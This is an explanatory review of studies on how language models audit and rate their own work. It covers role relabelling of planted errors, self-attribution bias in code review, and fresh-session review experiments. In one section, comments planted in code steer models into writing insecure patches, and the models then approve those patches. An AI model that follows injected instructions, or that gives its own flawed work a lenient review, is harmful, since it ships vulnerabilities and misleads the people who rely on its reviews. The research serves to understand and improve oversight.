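The agent in this experiment writes its intermediate reasoning in "thought" blocks inside its own messages. Chen and colleagues planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in one of these blocks. They then told the agent to audit its reasoning, explicitly identify any wrong intermediate result, and correct it before giving the final answer.

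In the baseline, the agent received only this instruction. In the other four conditions, it also received a second copy of the false claim, which appeared as one of the following:

- a user's message containing only the claim
- a user's message with "Wait," in front of the claim
- a result from a calculator tool
- a system message that presents the claim as something stored in memory

A program checked that every copy matched the original byte for byte. The original stayed in the agent's reasoning throughout, so the experiment added an outside version of the claim without removing the agent's own. The experiment also kept the conversation history, which Song's Cross-Context Review removes.

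The tasks were school mathematics, generated puzzles about the order of five items, and a set of multiple-choice logic questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the agent named the false claim and rejected it. The table gives the baseline rate in percent and the change in percentage points for three kinds of outside copy:

| Model and task | Audit only | User's message | Tool result | Memory |
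|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7 | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0.0 | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
| Phi-4, mathematics | 20.0 | +73.3 | +73.3 | +80.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, mathematics | 30.0 | +66.7 | not applicable | +66.7 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40.0 | +50.0 | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3 | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mathematics | 66.7 | +6.7 | 0.0 | +23.3 |
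| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), mathematics | 76.7 | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), mathematics | 53.3 | −3.3 | 0.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | +80.0 | +56.7 | +63.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | +93.3 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 66.7 | +6.7 | +16.7 | +13.3 |

At least one kind of outside copy produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 rows, or 9 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each row covers at most 30 tasks, so a single task shifts the result by at least 3.3 points. When the team repeated the mathematics test on Qwen2.5-72B in another batch, again at a temperature of zero, the baseline was 30.0% instead of 16.7%, and the memory condition was 80.0% instead of 70.0%. The large gains are too big to be explained by that much noise, but the ranking of the kinds of outside copy may be unreliable.

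The tasks were also ones where the audit alone tended to fail, so the baseline rates don't show how often agents overlook errors in general. Of the outside labels, memory worked best in most of the mathematics rows, while a plain user message worked best on the ordering puzzles.

Adding "Wait," to the user's message did better than the bare claim in only 2 of the 12 rows and worse in 8. This fits Tsui's finding that the word and the label work in different ways. "Wait" matters when the model is continuing its own message, because it interrupts the flow, but it adds little when the claim already comes from outside with a request to audit it.

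Reasoning models again had less room to improve, except for Qwen3-30B. DeepSeek-R1 named and rejected the false claim in all 57 of its trials, including those with no outside copy. Qwen3-30B, also in reasoning mode, did so in only about half of its baseline trials, and its rate rose 30 points in the memory version.

### Rejecting the error without improving the answer

Agents that didn't reject the false claim often still got the right answer. After the audit alone, Llama-3.3-70B never named the error in the mathematics problems, but 70.0% of its final answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B named it in 16.7% of trials and answered correctly in 76.7%. The agents recalculated the value and continued with the new one, without mentioning that the earlier step was wrong.

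Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents only needed to be more suspicious of their own work. They prompted the agents to distrust their reasoning but left the claim in the thought block, and this didn't produce the gain. The agents recomputed but rarely singled out the wrong step. The researchers conclude that the agents can verify the claim but have no practised way of rejecting part of their own reasoning, whereas models learn to answer and dispute statements from someone else.

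The outside copies had no clear effect on final answers. None of the eight changes on the two large open models was statistically significant, and the biggest gain in naming the error came with a drop in accuracy:

| Model and condition | Named and rejected the error (%) | Correct final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, audit only | 16.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, user's message | 43.3 | 86.7 |
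| Qwen2.5-72B, memory | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, audit only | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, tool result | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, memory | 86.7 | 56.7 |

With 30 tasks per condition, the experiment could easily miss a real effect of ten points in either direction. For Llama with the memory version, the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7. Chen and colleagues suggest that announcing a replacement value may commit an agent to a wrong one, while an agent that recalculates without announcing a value can still revise its answer.

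This complicates the finding from Tsui's benchmark that the label had a huge effect on whether models reached the right answer. The request to check may explain much of the difference between the two experiments, which both include Llama-3.3-70B. In Tsui's, which didn't ask for a review, the model corrected 27.5% of the planted mathematics errors in its own message. In Chen's, where the baseline includes an audit, it reached the right answer 70.0% of the time. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the problems and planted errors differ, but they suggest that asking for a check helps models reach many of the right answers they would otherwise miss because of the blind spot.

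These results give little reason to relabel the work if only the final answer matters. But an explicit rejection is much more useful when a person or another program relies on the intermediate steps, because a silent correction leaves a false statement in the record. Methods that encourage the model to redo its work can reduce explicit rejections. In the same setup, the Self-Refine loop lowered the rate of explicit rejection from 30.0% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, because the model solved the problem again without naming the false step.

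### How much of the effect is the role label?

Presenting a copy of the model's claim as someone else's repeats the claim, puts it near the end of the conversation, sets it apart from the surrounding text, and gives it a new role. Chen and colleagues separated these changes on the mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-72B.

Repeating the claim in another thought block, in the same late position, raised explicit rejection only from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more tasks out of 30. Marking off the claim with brackets, a text prefix or a wrapper that named no role raised it to between 33.3% and 40.0%. Putting the claim in a plain user message gave 43.3%, hardly better than the brackets. For this model, most of the user label's apparent effect came from marking the claim as a separate object.

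The memory version reached 70.0%, but the result depended heavily on the wording of its tag. The same system message scored 63.3% with the tag "retrieved", 50.0% with "note" and 30.0% with a nonsense word. The system role by itself was therefore no better than a pair of brackets. The paper's title attributes the effect to role relabelling, but this test suggests a broader explanation, that the agent is more likely to dispute a claim when the surrounding text presents it as a separate statement with a recognisable source. The researchers ran these controls on one model and one kind of task, so the user label may have a larger effect on Llama, which gained 60 points from it.

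The rejection rate also depended on how the audit request was worded. Across five wordings, it ranged from 40.0% to 70.0% with the memory version and from 10.0% to 33.3% at baseline. The memory version raised the rate with every wording, though in one case by only 6.7 points. Chen and colleagues attribute that small gain to the wording, which asked the agent to point out any wrong value by name and so already had some of the label's effect. This explanation is only partly convincing, because two other wordings also asked the agent to say which value was wrong and produced much larger gains.

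A developer can change any of these labels within one conversation, for example by pasting the author model's answer into a user message and asking for a review. So even where changing the label helps, the benefit doesn't require a separate critic.

The experimenters also knew which claim was false and copied only that one, which told the agent where to look. In practice, a critic that receives a whole solution has to find the bad step first, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could repair an error once someone showed them its location but struggled to find it. They propose selecting suspicious steps by another method, such as disagreement between several sampled answers, before relabelling them. They didn't test what happens when the selected step is correct, so their experiment, like Tsui's, doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

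### When the claim from outside is false

A model that checks outside text might also accept false claims from it. To test this, Chen and colleagues took tasks that the agents already solved and inserted a false claim as a user's message, a tool result or a memory. They used the two large open models on mathematics and ordering puzzles, sometimes with a calculator available. In every condition, the agent's final answer adopted the false claim in at most 3.3% of trials.

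The researchers contrast this 3.3% rate for outside claims with a rate of about 83% for false claims in the agent's own reasoning. The comparison exaggerates the difference. The 83% appears to be the share of baseline trials in which Qwen2.5-72B failed to reject the claim explicitly, while the 3.3% is the share in which a final answer adopted it. Qwen2.5-72B's final answers were wrong in 23.3% of the baseline trials. That is still well above 3.3%, but the researchers selected the baseline tasks because the audit had failed on them, and the tasks with outside claims because the agent could solve them.

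A one-sentence instruction also removed much of the resistance to outside claims. When Qwen2.5-72B was told to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the share of final answers that adopted the false claim rose from 3.3% to 70.0%. Telling it to verify the memory first left the share at 3.3%. Labelling text as a memory or a tool result did not have this effect by itself. A developer who gives a critic the author model's notes and tells it to rely on them may lose the scrutiny that the outside label would otherwise encourage.

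## Rating code in the conversation that wrote it and in a new one

The experiments with relabelled errors mostly used mistakes that the researchers had planted. Developers more often ask a coding agent to check something it has just written. Khullar and colleagues had models write code and then rate it, and they varied how the conversation presented the code to the rater. They found that models rated the same work more favourably when the conversation implied that the models had produced it, and they call this self-attribution bias.

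### Three formats for the same patch

The model rates a patch, a set of changes to an existing program, in one of three formats. In the same-turn format, it writes the patch and rates how correct it is in a single response. In the previous-turn format, the patch is in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks for a rating of "the above patch". The baseline format is a new conversation in which the user's message presents the patch as a proposed fix without saying who wrote it.

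All three formats use the same rubric. A patch that fails most tests should get a 3 or 4, and one that should pass them all gets a 9 or 10. (The printed prompts use a scale from 1 to 10, although the main text describes it as 0 to 10.)

Khullar and colleagues also compared models' ratings of their own patches (on-policy) with their ratings of other models' patches (off-policy). In the previous-turn format, they inserted the other model's patch as an assistant message. This controls for the format itself, because if asking for the rating in a follow-up question were enough to make it more favourable than in a fresh request, other models' patches would be rated more favourably too.

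They count ten models but name eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two open models from OpenAI. All date from 2025 or earlier.

The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark that pairs real GitHub issues with tests. Khullar and colleagues kept issues that a weaker model, Llama-70B, had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common and plausible. Each model made one attempt per issue. A patch counted as correct only if it passed every test, so the correctness labels don't depend on any model's rating.

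### How well the ratings separated good patches from bad

The model's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one passing patch and one failing patch, the model would rate the failing patch higher in about 1 of 100 pairs in the new conversation, 8 in the previous-turn format and 11 in the same-turn format. When the patches came from another model, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats.

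It isn't clear which model these numbers describe. Khullar and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater in the text. But according to the caption of the figure they cite, GPT-5 wrote all the patches and rated them in the on-policy condition, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them in the off-policy condition. If the caption is right, the comparison between a model's own patches and another model's also changes the rater, and Sonnet may be a better judge of GPT-5's code than GPT-5 is. The drop from 0.99 to 0.92 or 0.89 doesn't have this problem, because on either reading one model rated its own patches in all three formats.

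The same-turn figure for another model's patches is also odd. Khullar and colleagues say elsewhere that they report no same-turn results for such patches, because they can't insert outside work into the middle of a reasoning model's response. The previous-turn figures, 0.92 and 0.99, are probably safer to compare.

The evidence for an on-policy effect extends beyond this pair of models. The researchers also had the models rate each other's patches and measured how far each rating moved between the baseline and the other formats. The increases occurred mostly when a model rated its own patch. In their summary on the forum LessWrong, Khullar and colleagues add that models showed minimal leniency towards their own code in a new conversation. The bias therefore seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that it appears as the author in the conversation.

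Nor can the shift come from a preference for one's own style of text, because the style is the same in every format.

In an appendix, Khullar and colleagues write that they told the raters in these cross-model tests that a different model had produced the work. That statement could explain part of the difference, although their separate test of such statements suggests that the part would be small.

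### Why higher ratings for wrong patches are worse than higher ratings for everything

The formats that raised ratings raised them more for patches that failed their tests than for patches that passed. This does more harm than an equal rise for all patches would.

Suppose a reviewer gives two good patches a 7 and a 9, and two bad ones a 3 and a 5. A pass mark of 6 sorts them correctly. If the reviewer adds a point to every score, the developer can raise the pass mark to 7 and get the same decisions. But if only the bad patches gain, by three points each, they end up at 6 and 8, and the scores lose some of the information that separated good from bad. The developer can't restore it with a stricter pass mark. A pass mark of 7 lets one bad patch through, and a pass mark of 9 blocks both bad patches but also one of the good ones.

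Some of the asymmetry may come from the scale, because a patch rated 9 can rise by only one point while a patch rated 4 can rise by six. Whatever the cause, the reviewer gets worse at telling stronger patches from weaker ones.

In a critique loop, a wrong patch that gets a high rating usually goes unrevised. The bias therefore lowers *f*, the chance that the loop fixes a wrong answer, because the reviewer detects fewer wrong answers. Leniency also protects right answers from needless changes, but this benefit is much smaller than the harm, since a good reviewer would mostly have left them alone.

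### Approving insecure patches

Khullar and colleagues ran a second code test, this one about security holes. They planted comments in the SWE-bench code that looked like maintainers' notes and were designed to make the model write unsafe code. Some comments led to database queries that an attacker could hijack, and others led to dependencies with no fixed version. Hiding instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection.

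The researchers kept only the cases where the model had followed the planted comment and produced a vulnerable patch. They asked it to rate the security risk or to recommend whether the project should accept the patch. In one setting, self-attribution made the model five times as likely to approve the patch. The approval rate rose most in the previous-turn format, whereas the ratings of correctness were affected most in the same-turn format. Finishing the response before asking for a review therefore doesn't reliably reduce the problem.

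The fivefold difference is the most striking result in the paper and shouldn't be taken as typical. Every patch in this test was insecure, so the test can't show whether the reviewer became more willing to approve all code or only bad code. The correctness test is more informative here because it includes both good and bad patches.

The bias also appears outside code. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports that models the researchers had forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

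### Telling the model who wrote the patch

To test whether a model goes easy on a patch because it knows the patch is its own, Khullar and colleagues changed only the stated author. In a new conversation, they told the model that it had written the insecure patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Risk ratings fell by much more when the model rated a patch it had generated earlier in the same conversation.

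Telling the rater to judge "objectively" or "fairly" made little difference. Removing the word "your" from a review prompt, or asking for honesty, probably won't help much either.

This also makes it less likely that the neutral prompt in Liu and colleagues' experiments did better because it left out "your previous answer". However, Khullar's result concerns ratings of code, while Liu's models had to revise answers to questions.

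Strangely, authorship matters much when the conversation implies it but little when the user states it. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to the way people defend choices they have already made, but they leave the mechanism to future work. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), which studies how confidently models predict text, may offer a lead. The researchers measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens and high when it spreads it over many. They gave Llama-3.1-70B answers to 20 prompts, some its own and some from four other models, and presented each answer in an assistant message, in a user message and with no chat format.

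Llama's entropy was lower on its own answers than on those from any other source, and the assistant label reduced it further. The version of Llama without chat training did not have lower entropy on its own text. When G. and Lindsey repeated the test with all five models as readers, each had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

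So models respond to their own text and to the assistant label even when nobody tells them who wrote what. They are much worse at recognising their own work when asked directly. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) found that five models were close to chance at saying whether they had written a piece of code. The trigger for the bias is probably closer to this automatic response than to an explicit belief about authorship.

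However, G. and Lindsey didn't measure ratings, and confidence about the next word isn't the same as leniency. Their models also had lower entropy on their own text when it appeared in a user message. If lower entropy alone made a model lenient, Khullar's models should also have favoured their own code in a new conversation, but they hardly did.

Another gap in Khullar's experiment is that none of the three formats separates the effect of the role label from that of the conversation history. A LessWrong reader commenting on Khullar and colleagues' summary asked a related question about how much of the effect came from the work appearing twice in the context and how much from the process that led up to it.

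### More reasoning, and why it helped elsewhere

Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on hidden reasoning before it rated the insecure patches, and found no consistent effect on the bias. Longer reasoning weakened it in some cases. They suggest this happens because a long stretch of reasoning makes the conversation look less like the one in which the model wrote the patch. This experiment covered only one model and one kind of task.

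The result seems to clash with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot for errors in their own messages, but the two tasks are quite different. Tsui's reasoning models were partway through an answer, and their training had rewarded backtracking to reach the right result. Khullar's models had to give a finished patch a numerical rating. Training a model to reach correct answers doesn't obviously teach it to rate its own flawed patch accurately.

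The blind spot appeared with planted errors that the models had not made, whereas the self-attribution bias in Khullar's code tests mostly disappeared when another model had written the code. This suggests that the two are separate problems. Asking for a review also seems to greatly reduce the blind spot, while self-attribution bias appears after the user has asked for one.

Reasoning could still help a reviewer, despite Khullar's result. The bias is a gap between two formats, and extra reasoning could improve the ratings in both without changing the gap. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested reviewers only in new sessions. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that other agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. Each model worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that affects how much it thinks and how much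 it uses its tools. The reviewers could read the project's code and run their own tests.

All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 of them were wrong by a stricter standard. Going from low to high effort reduced the share of wrong patches that the reviewer accepted:

| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
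| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Opus wrongly rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every effort level, so its extra catches didn't come with more false alarms. Part of the gain may come from running code, which Khullar's raters didn't do. Two of Shen's three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses an AI reviewer of this kind, although they registered the analysis of Opus in advance.

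### Testing a reviewer on other models' work

Developers often evaluate a reviewer on a fixed collection of work, because they can label it once and reuse it for every new model. Khullar's results show how this can mislead them. Suppose a developer is choosing between a follow-up question and a review in a new conversation. On stored patches from another model, the follow-up question gets an AUROC of 0.99, matching the new conversation's score in Khullar's test. It also takes less computation, because the system can reuse stored calculations from earlier in the conversation. The developer picks the follow-up question, but its AUROC is only 0.92 in use, when the model reviews its own patches.

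The pass mark will also be too low if the developer chose it from ratings of other models' patches, so too many of the model's own bad patches will pass.

The remedy is to test the whole procedure by having the model write the patches, running tests to find which are correct, and then having the model rate them in the same kind of conversation that the developer plans to use. This takes more work, because each new model needs a new set of patches and labels. Stored patches are less misleading for a reviewer that always works in a new conversation, since the models in Khullar's study rated code there about the same regardless of who wrote it.

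That may not hold for every kind of work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge answers to questions about medical images, using a fresh prompt that hid which model had written each answer. The models still tended to favour their own answers, on average more strongly when those answers were wrong. A new conversation can't remove this form of leniency, because a model that found a wrong answer convincing once may well find it convincing again.

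### How far the code results reach

The AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation seems surprisingly high, given that Shen's reviewers accepted nearly half of the wrong patches even at high effort and with the ability to run tests. The results probably differ because Khullar's wrong patches had failed the benchmark's tests, while Shen's had passed them and contained subtler faults. A new conversation may restore a model's ability to spot fairly clear failures without making it a reliable reviewer of plausible code.

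The tests that supply the labels are also imperfect. Shen and colleagues report that stronger tests reject 18.6% of the patches from 39 agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose tests people had screened for fairness. So some of Khullar's "correct" patches are probably wrong, and reviewers got credit for approving them. The stronger tests, in turn, are sometimes too strict, requiring things that the issue doesn't specify. This may be true for 32 of Shen's 55 wrong patches, and without those 32 the benefit of high effort is no longer statistically clear for any of the three models.

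Another LessWrong reader noticed that almost all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches no higher than those of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, and wondered whether the ratings carried much information. This is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between formats.

Khullar and colleagues describe their prompts and datasets as simple, and each patch was a single attempt. A real coding agent may work for hours, running tests and revising its code many times before a review. By then the software may have shortened the early part of the conversation to save space, which could weaken the bias by removing signs that the model wrote the code. A longer history could also strengthen the bias. Khullar and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

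In longer sessions, agents often fail to catch or fix their own errors, but the evidence doesn't show why. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. They almost always checked their finished work, and when a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only about half of those they correctly detected. Self-attribution bias may explain some of the missed errors, but weak tests or missing knowledge would produce the same pattern.

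The bias may also matter less when the model has a more concrete task than giving a rating. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) offered four models program-verified corrections to their own drafts, and found little or no sign that they accepted these corrections less often than a fresh model would.

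## Reviewing a document in a fresh session: the Cross-Context Review experiment

Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate code. In the Cross-Context Review experiment of March 2026, Song instead had Claude Opus 4.6 list the errors in a piece of work, either in the session that produced it or in a fresh one. The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session did clearly better, but Song withdrew most of that claim in a later revision.

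### Thirty works with five errors each

Opus wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the model then planted five errors in each of the 30 works: a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, something that would fail in real use, a passage readers could misunderstand, and an important omission. For example, one program counted Saturdays as business days, and one talk credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

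Opus reviewed the works under four conditions:

- **Single self-review:** the request for a review follows the conversation that produced the work.
- **Second self-review:** after one review in that conversation, the user asks for another.
- **Fresh session with the request:** a new session receives the original request and the work.
- **Fresh session, work only:** a new session receives nothing but the work and the review prompt. Song calls this Cross-Context Review.

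Song ran each condition three times on all 30 works. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, later audited the records and excluded one run of the single self-review because its origin was uncertain. The remaining reviews gave these averages, in percent:

| Condition | Reviews | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 90 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Single self-review | 60 | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
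| Fresh session with the request | 90 | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Second self-review | 90 | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

All four conditions missed most of the errors. The work-only reviewer found 48% of the wrong facts and 37% of the contradictions, but only 13% of the problems that would appear in real use. Its F1 score was 40.7% on code, 24.5% on tutorials and 20.7% on scripts.

The fresh session's small lead over the single self-review comes entirely from precision. It caught slightly fewer of the planted errors but reported fewer things that the scoring counted as false.

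### How the first run misled

Version 1 claimed that the work-only review beat all three alternatives. The p-values were 0.008 against the single self-review, 0.004 against the fresh session with the request, and below 0.001 against the second self-review. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.) But these tests used only the first of the three runs. The F1 scores for each run, in percent, were:

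| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Single self-review | 25.7 | 28.6 | 19.4 (excluded) |
| Fresh session with the request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| Second self-review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

The work-only review came first only in run 1. The single self-review beat it in run 2, and the other two conditions beat it in run 3.

The tests in version 1 compared the conditions work by work, so they can show whether an advantage holds across the 30 works, but not whether it would recur if someone reran the reviews. The work-only reviewer found 56 of the 150 errors in run 1, 37 in run 2 and 29 in run 3. If it caught each error independently and at a constant rate, its count would typically fall within about five of its average. The actual spread may be wider because reviews catch several errors in the same work together, and something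 about the sessions may also have changed between runs.

Version 2 averages the runs and adjusts the p-values for multiple comparisons. It describes only the advantage over the second self-review as robust (28.6% against 21.7%, adjusted p = 0.004). The leads over the single self-review (p = 0.26) and the fresh session with the request (p = 0.057) are no longer significant.

The result for the single self-review is weak evidence in either direction because it depends on whether one excluded run of 30 reviews is counted. Including that run lowers the self-review's average from 27.1% to 24.5% and gives an unadjusted p-value of 0.021. Excluding it seems reasonable, since the scripts written for it used different wording for the review request.

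Even the robust advantage comes mostly from run 1. The work-only review led the second self-review by 18.5 points in run 1 and by 2.5 in run 2, then trailed it by 0.2 in run 3. Without run 1, the work-only review averages about 24.4% and the second self-review about 23.2%.

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a similar problem. In a single-session test, a structured review prompt found two faults that an unstructured one missed. When the researchers repeated the test three times on the same Claude model in independent sessions, the unstructured prompt also found both faults, although its description of one earned only partial credit.

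As of early October 2026, nobody outside Song's own project appears to have replicated the Cross-Context Review experiment.

### A second review is a different task

In the second self-review, the user thanks the model, says that it may have missed something, and asks it to check again, especially the parts it didn't point out before. This condition therefore differs from the fresh session in more than its conversation history, because the model is making a second attempt, has been told that errors may remain, and is directed away from those it has already reported. If the score covers only the second list of findings, as its low recall suggests, a model that follows the instruction will lose credit for the easiest errors.

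Version 1 cites the poor result of the second self-review as evidence that the benefit comes from separation rather than repetition. The single self-review is a better comparison for measuring the effect of separation alone, and it scored about the same as the fresh session.

Song's follow-up on the same works, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), found that a second review lowers F1 in a fresh session too. One fresh review scored 37.6%, while the combined findings of two scored 26.3%. The combined list averaged 18.4 findings, compared with 9.3 for the single review. Each work had only five planted errors, so most of the additional findings had to count as false. The two-review condition had only one run, but the result still makes it hard to attribute the gap in the original experiment to the fresh session.

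Combining reviews more selectively worked slightly better. Keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of three independent fresh reviews gave an F1 of 39.3%.

### What the same-session reviewer received

All the reviews ran in separately launched sessions through the agent tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, so the "same-session" reviewer did not directly continue the conversation that produced the work. This may not matter if the copied history was complete and had the right role labels.

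According to Song, the main script placed the review request after the conversation that produced the work, but there is no record of the prompts that the sessions actually received, so it's unclear how they presented that conversation. If it arrived as one block in a user's message, the model's earlier work would have lost its assistant label, which could have removed some of the cues behind self-attribution bias.

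The review request, as specified, also included the work itself, so even in the same-session conditions the model would have seen the copy under review in a user's message. Putting an error in a user's message often makes models more willing to reject it, so Song's self-review may have been stronger than ordinary self-critique.

Another difficulty is that Opus inserted the planted errors in separate sessions, so the conversation that produced each work contained none of the reasoning behind them. That conversation seems unlikely to have included the clean original, because the reviewer could then have found every planted error by comparing the two versions, but recall was 28.3%. If it included the altered version, the model appeared to have made mistakes that it hadn't made in that conversation.

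Either way, the self-reviewer wasn't checking for mistakes it had made itself in the conversation. A fresh session might help more with those, since Khullar and colleagues found that models were lenient mainly towards code they had actually written.

Song gives one informal example with natural errors, from the draft of the Cross-Context Review paper. A fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. A later session focused on checking references and found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries. The earlier session had missed them all. Song didn't run a same-session review for comparison, and the later session may have succeeded because its task was narrower.

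### Scoring by keywords in two languages

A program scored each finding to decide whether it matched a planted error. A finding earned three points for the same line number as the error, or one point for a line number within five of it. It could earn up to four more points for shared keywords and one for the same type of error. A finding with at least two points counted as a match.

A complaint about something else on the right line could therefore count as a detection. So could a finding three lines away that named the right type of error but shared no keywords with it. If a reviewer correctly reported a fault that Opus had made while writing the work, the program counted the report as false, which may explain some of the low precision.

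These mistakes matter most if they affect some conditions more than others, and the language of the reviews could have caused this. The program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. In run 1, 20 of the 30 work-only reviews were in English, so they probably earned fewer keyword points. But Opus may review better in English, which would have helped the fresh session for a reason unrelated to its missing history.

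Version 2 argues that language can't explain the whole result, because the fresh session with the request also produced English reviews and did worse. But Song's later audit describes the run-1 reviews as mostly Korean in every condition except work-only. If the audit is right, that argument fails, and in the run behind version 1's claims, the effect of language is hard to separate from that of the fresh session.

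The absolute scores also depend heavily on the matching program. Song revised it for the follow-up to handle Korean word endings, and the F1 for a single fresh review rose from 28.6% to 37.6%. One fresh review beat a question-and-answer review at every matching threshold Song tried. But the follow-up didn't include a same-session review, so it doesn't retest the original comparison.

### Should the critic see the original request?

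A critic may need the request to notice that the work solves the wrong problem. But Song suggests that the request may also anchor the reviewer, who then checks the stated requirements and overlooks faults that they don't mention. In the later experiment, Song tested this on three other models as well. The results, in percent, were:

| Reviewer | F1 with request | F1 without | Recall with request | Recall without |
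|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8 | 28.6 | 21.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 38.4 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 29.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 23.9 |

All four models caught more of the planted errors without the request, which fits the anchoring explanation. But Song didn't test the gains of the other three models for significance, and Gemini Flash's gain in F1 shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if failed sessions count as zero. The prompts also differed in that the one with the request told the reviewer the work was an AI's output, while the work-only one didn't say who wrote it.

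The choice of planted errors also biases the results in favour of withholding the request. A reviewer can recognise a wrong fact or a contradiction without knowing the assignment, and perhaps only some of the omissions would be easier to spot with it. None of the planted errors made the work solve the wrong problem. The experiment can therefore show the harm of including the request but hardly any of the benefit. Its results give developers little reason to hide the request when they care about whether the work meets it.

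Giving reviewers less information does not always help either. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, some reviewers could ask the author questions before reviewing the work again. Reviewers that received their earlier questions and the author's answers scored 30.3%, those that received only the questions scored 29.3%, and those that started afresh scored 26.3%. However, the exchange led some reviewers to criticise the conversation instead of the work.

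In *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Song studied whether models had already seen benchmark problems, and kept three analysts from reading each other's conclusions. This restriction is easier to justify than withholding the request, because an analyst can judge the evidence without knowing a colleague's verdict.

### Does a fresh context restore outside feedback?

Brilliant (2026) makes the theoretical case for fresh sessions in a January preprint, *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*. Brilliant argues that self-critique fails because the author and the critic tend to make errors on the same questions. People get around this by returning to a draft the next day or showing it to a colleague. A fresh context is supposed to help a model in a similar way by removing the reasoning that led to the mistake.

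Let G be the answer, T whether it is correct, S the critic's score, and Z the blind spots that the author and critic share. Brilliant assumes that, once we know G and Z, S reveals nothing more about T. It follows that:

I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

Here I(T; S | G) is the information, in bits, that the score adds about correctness when we know the answer. The critic can't add more information than knowing the shared blind spots would. The same limit applies to any number of repeated critiques, so ten approvals from the same critic may add no more information than one.

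A second result limits how much evidence an approval can provide. If a critic approves 99% of wrong answers, its approval provides at most log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits, of evidence that an answer is correct. For comparison, in the code review study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort approved 45% of the wrong patches and 33 of the 35 correct ones. Its approval roughly doubled the odds that a patch was correct, which is about one bit of evidence.

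The mathematics is sound, but the first result depends mostly on its assumption, which rules out a critic that works through the question again. Such a critic can learn whether the answer is correct even when the answer and the shared blind spots don't reveal it.

The theorem also doesn't show that a fresh context helps. Unlike a critic with test results or source documents, a fresh copy of the model has no information that the author model lacks. A fresh context can only help the model make better use of the information it already has, by removing text that would mislead it. Brilliant acknowledges that blind spots in the weights remain in a fresh context, and reports no controlled experiment.

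The preprint does make a testable prediction, that fresh critics should catch errors that self-critique in the original context misses. In Song's experiment, they didn't catch more errors overall, with a recall of 27.1% against 28.3% for the single self-review. They could still have caught different ones. Song checked this by taking pairs of reviews and dividing the number of errors that both found by the number that at least one found. The average overlaps were:

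| Pair of reviews | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| Two work-only reviews in fresh sessions | 52.2 |
| Two single self-reviews | 61.8 |
| One of each | 59.9 |

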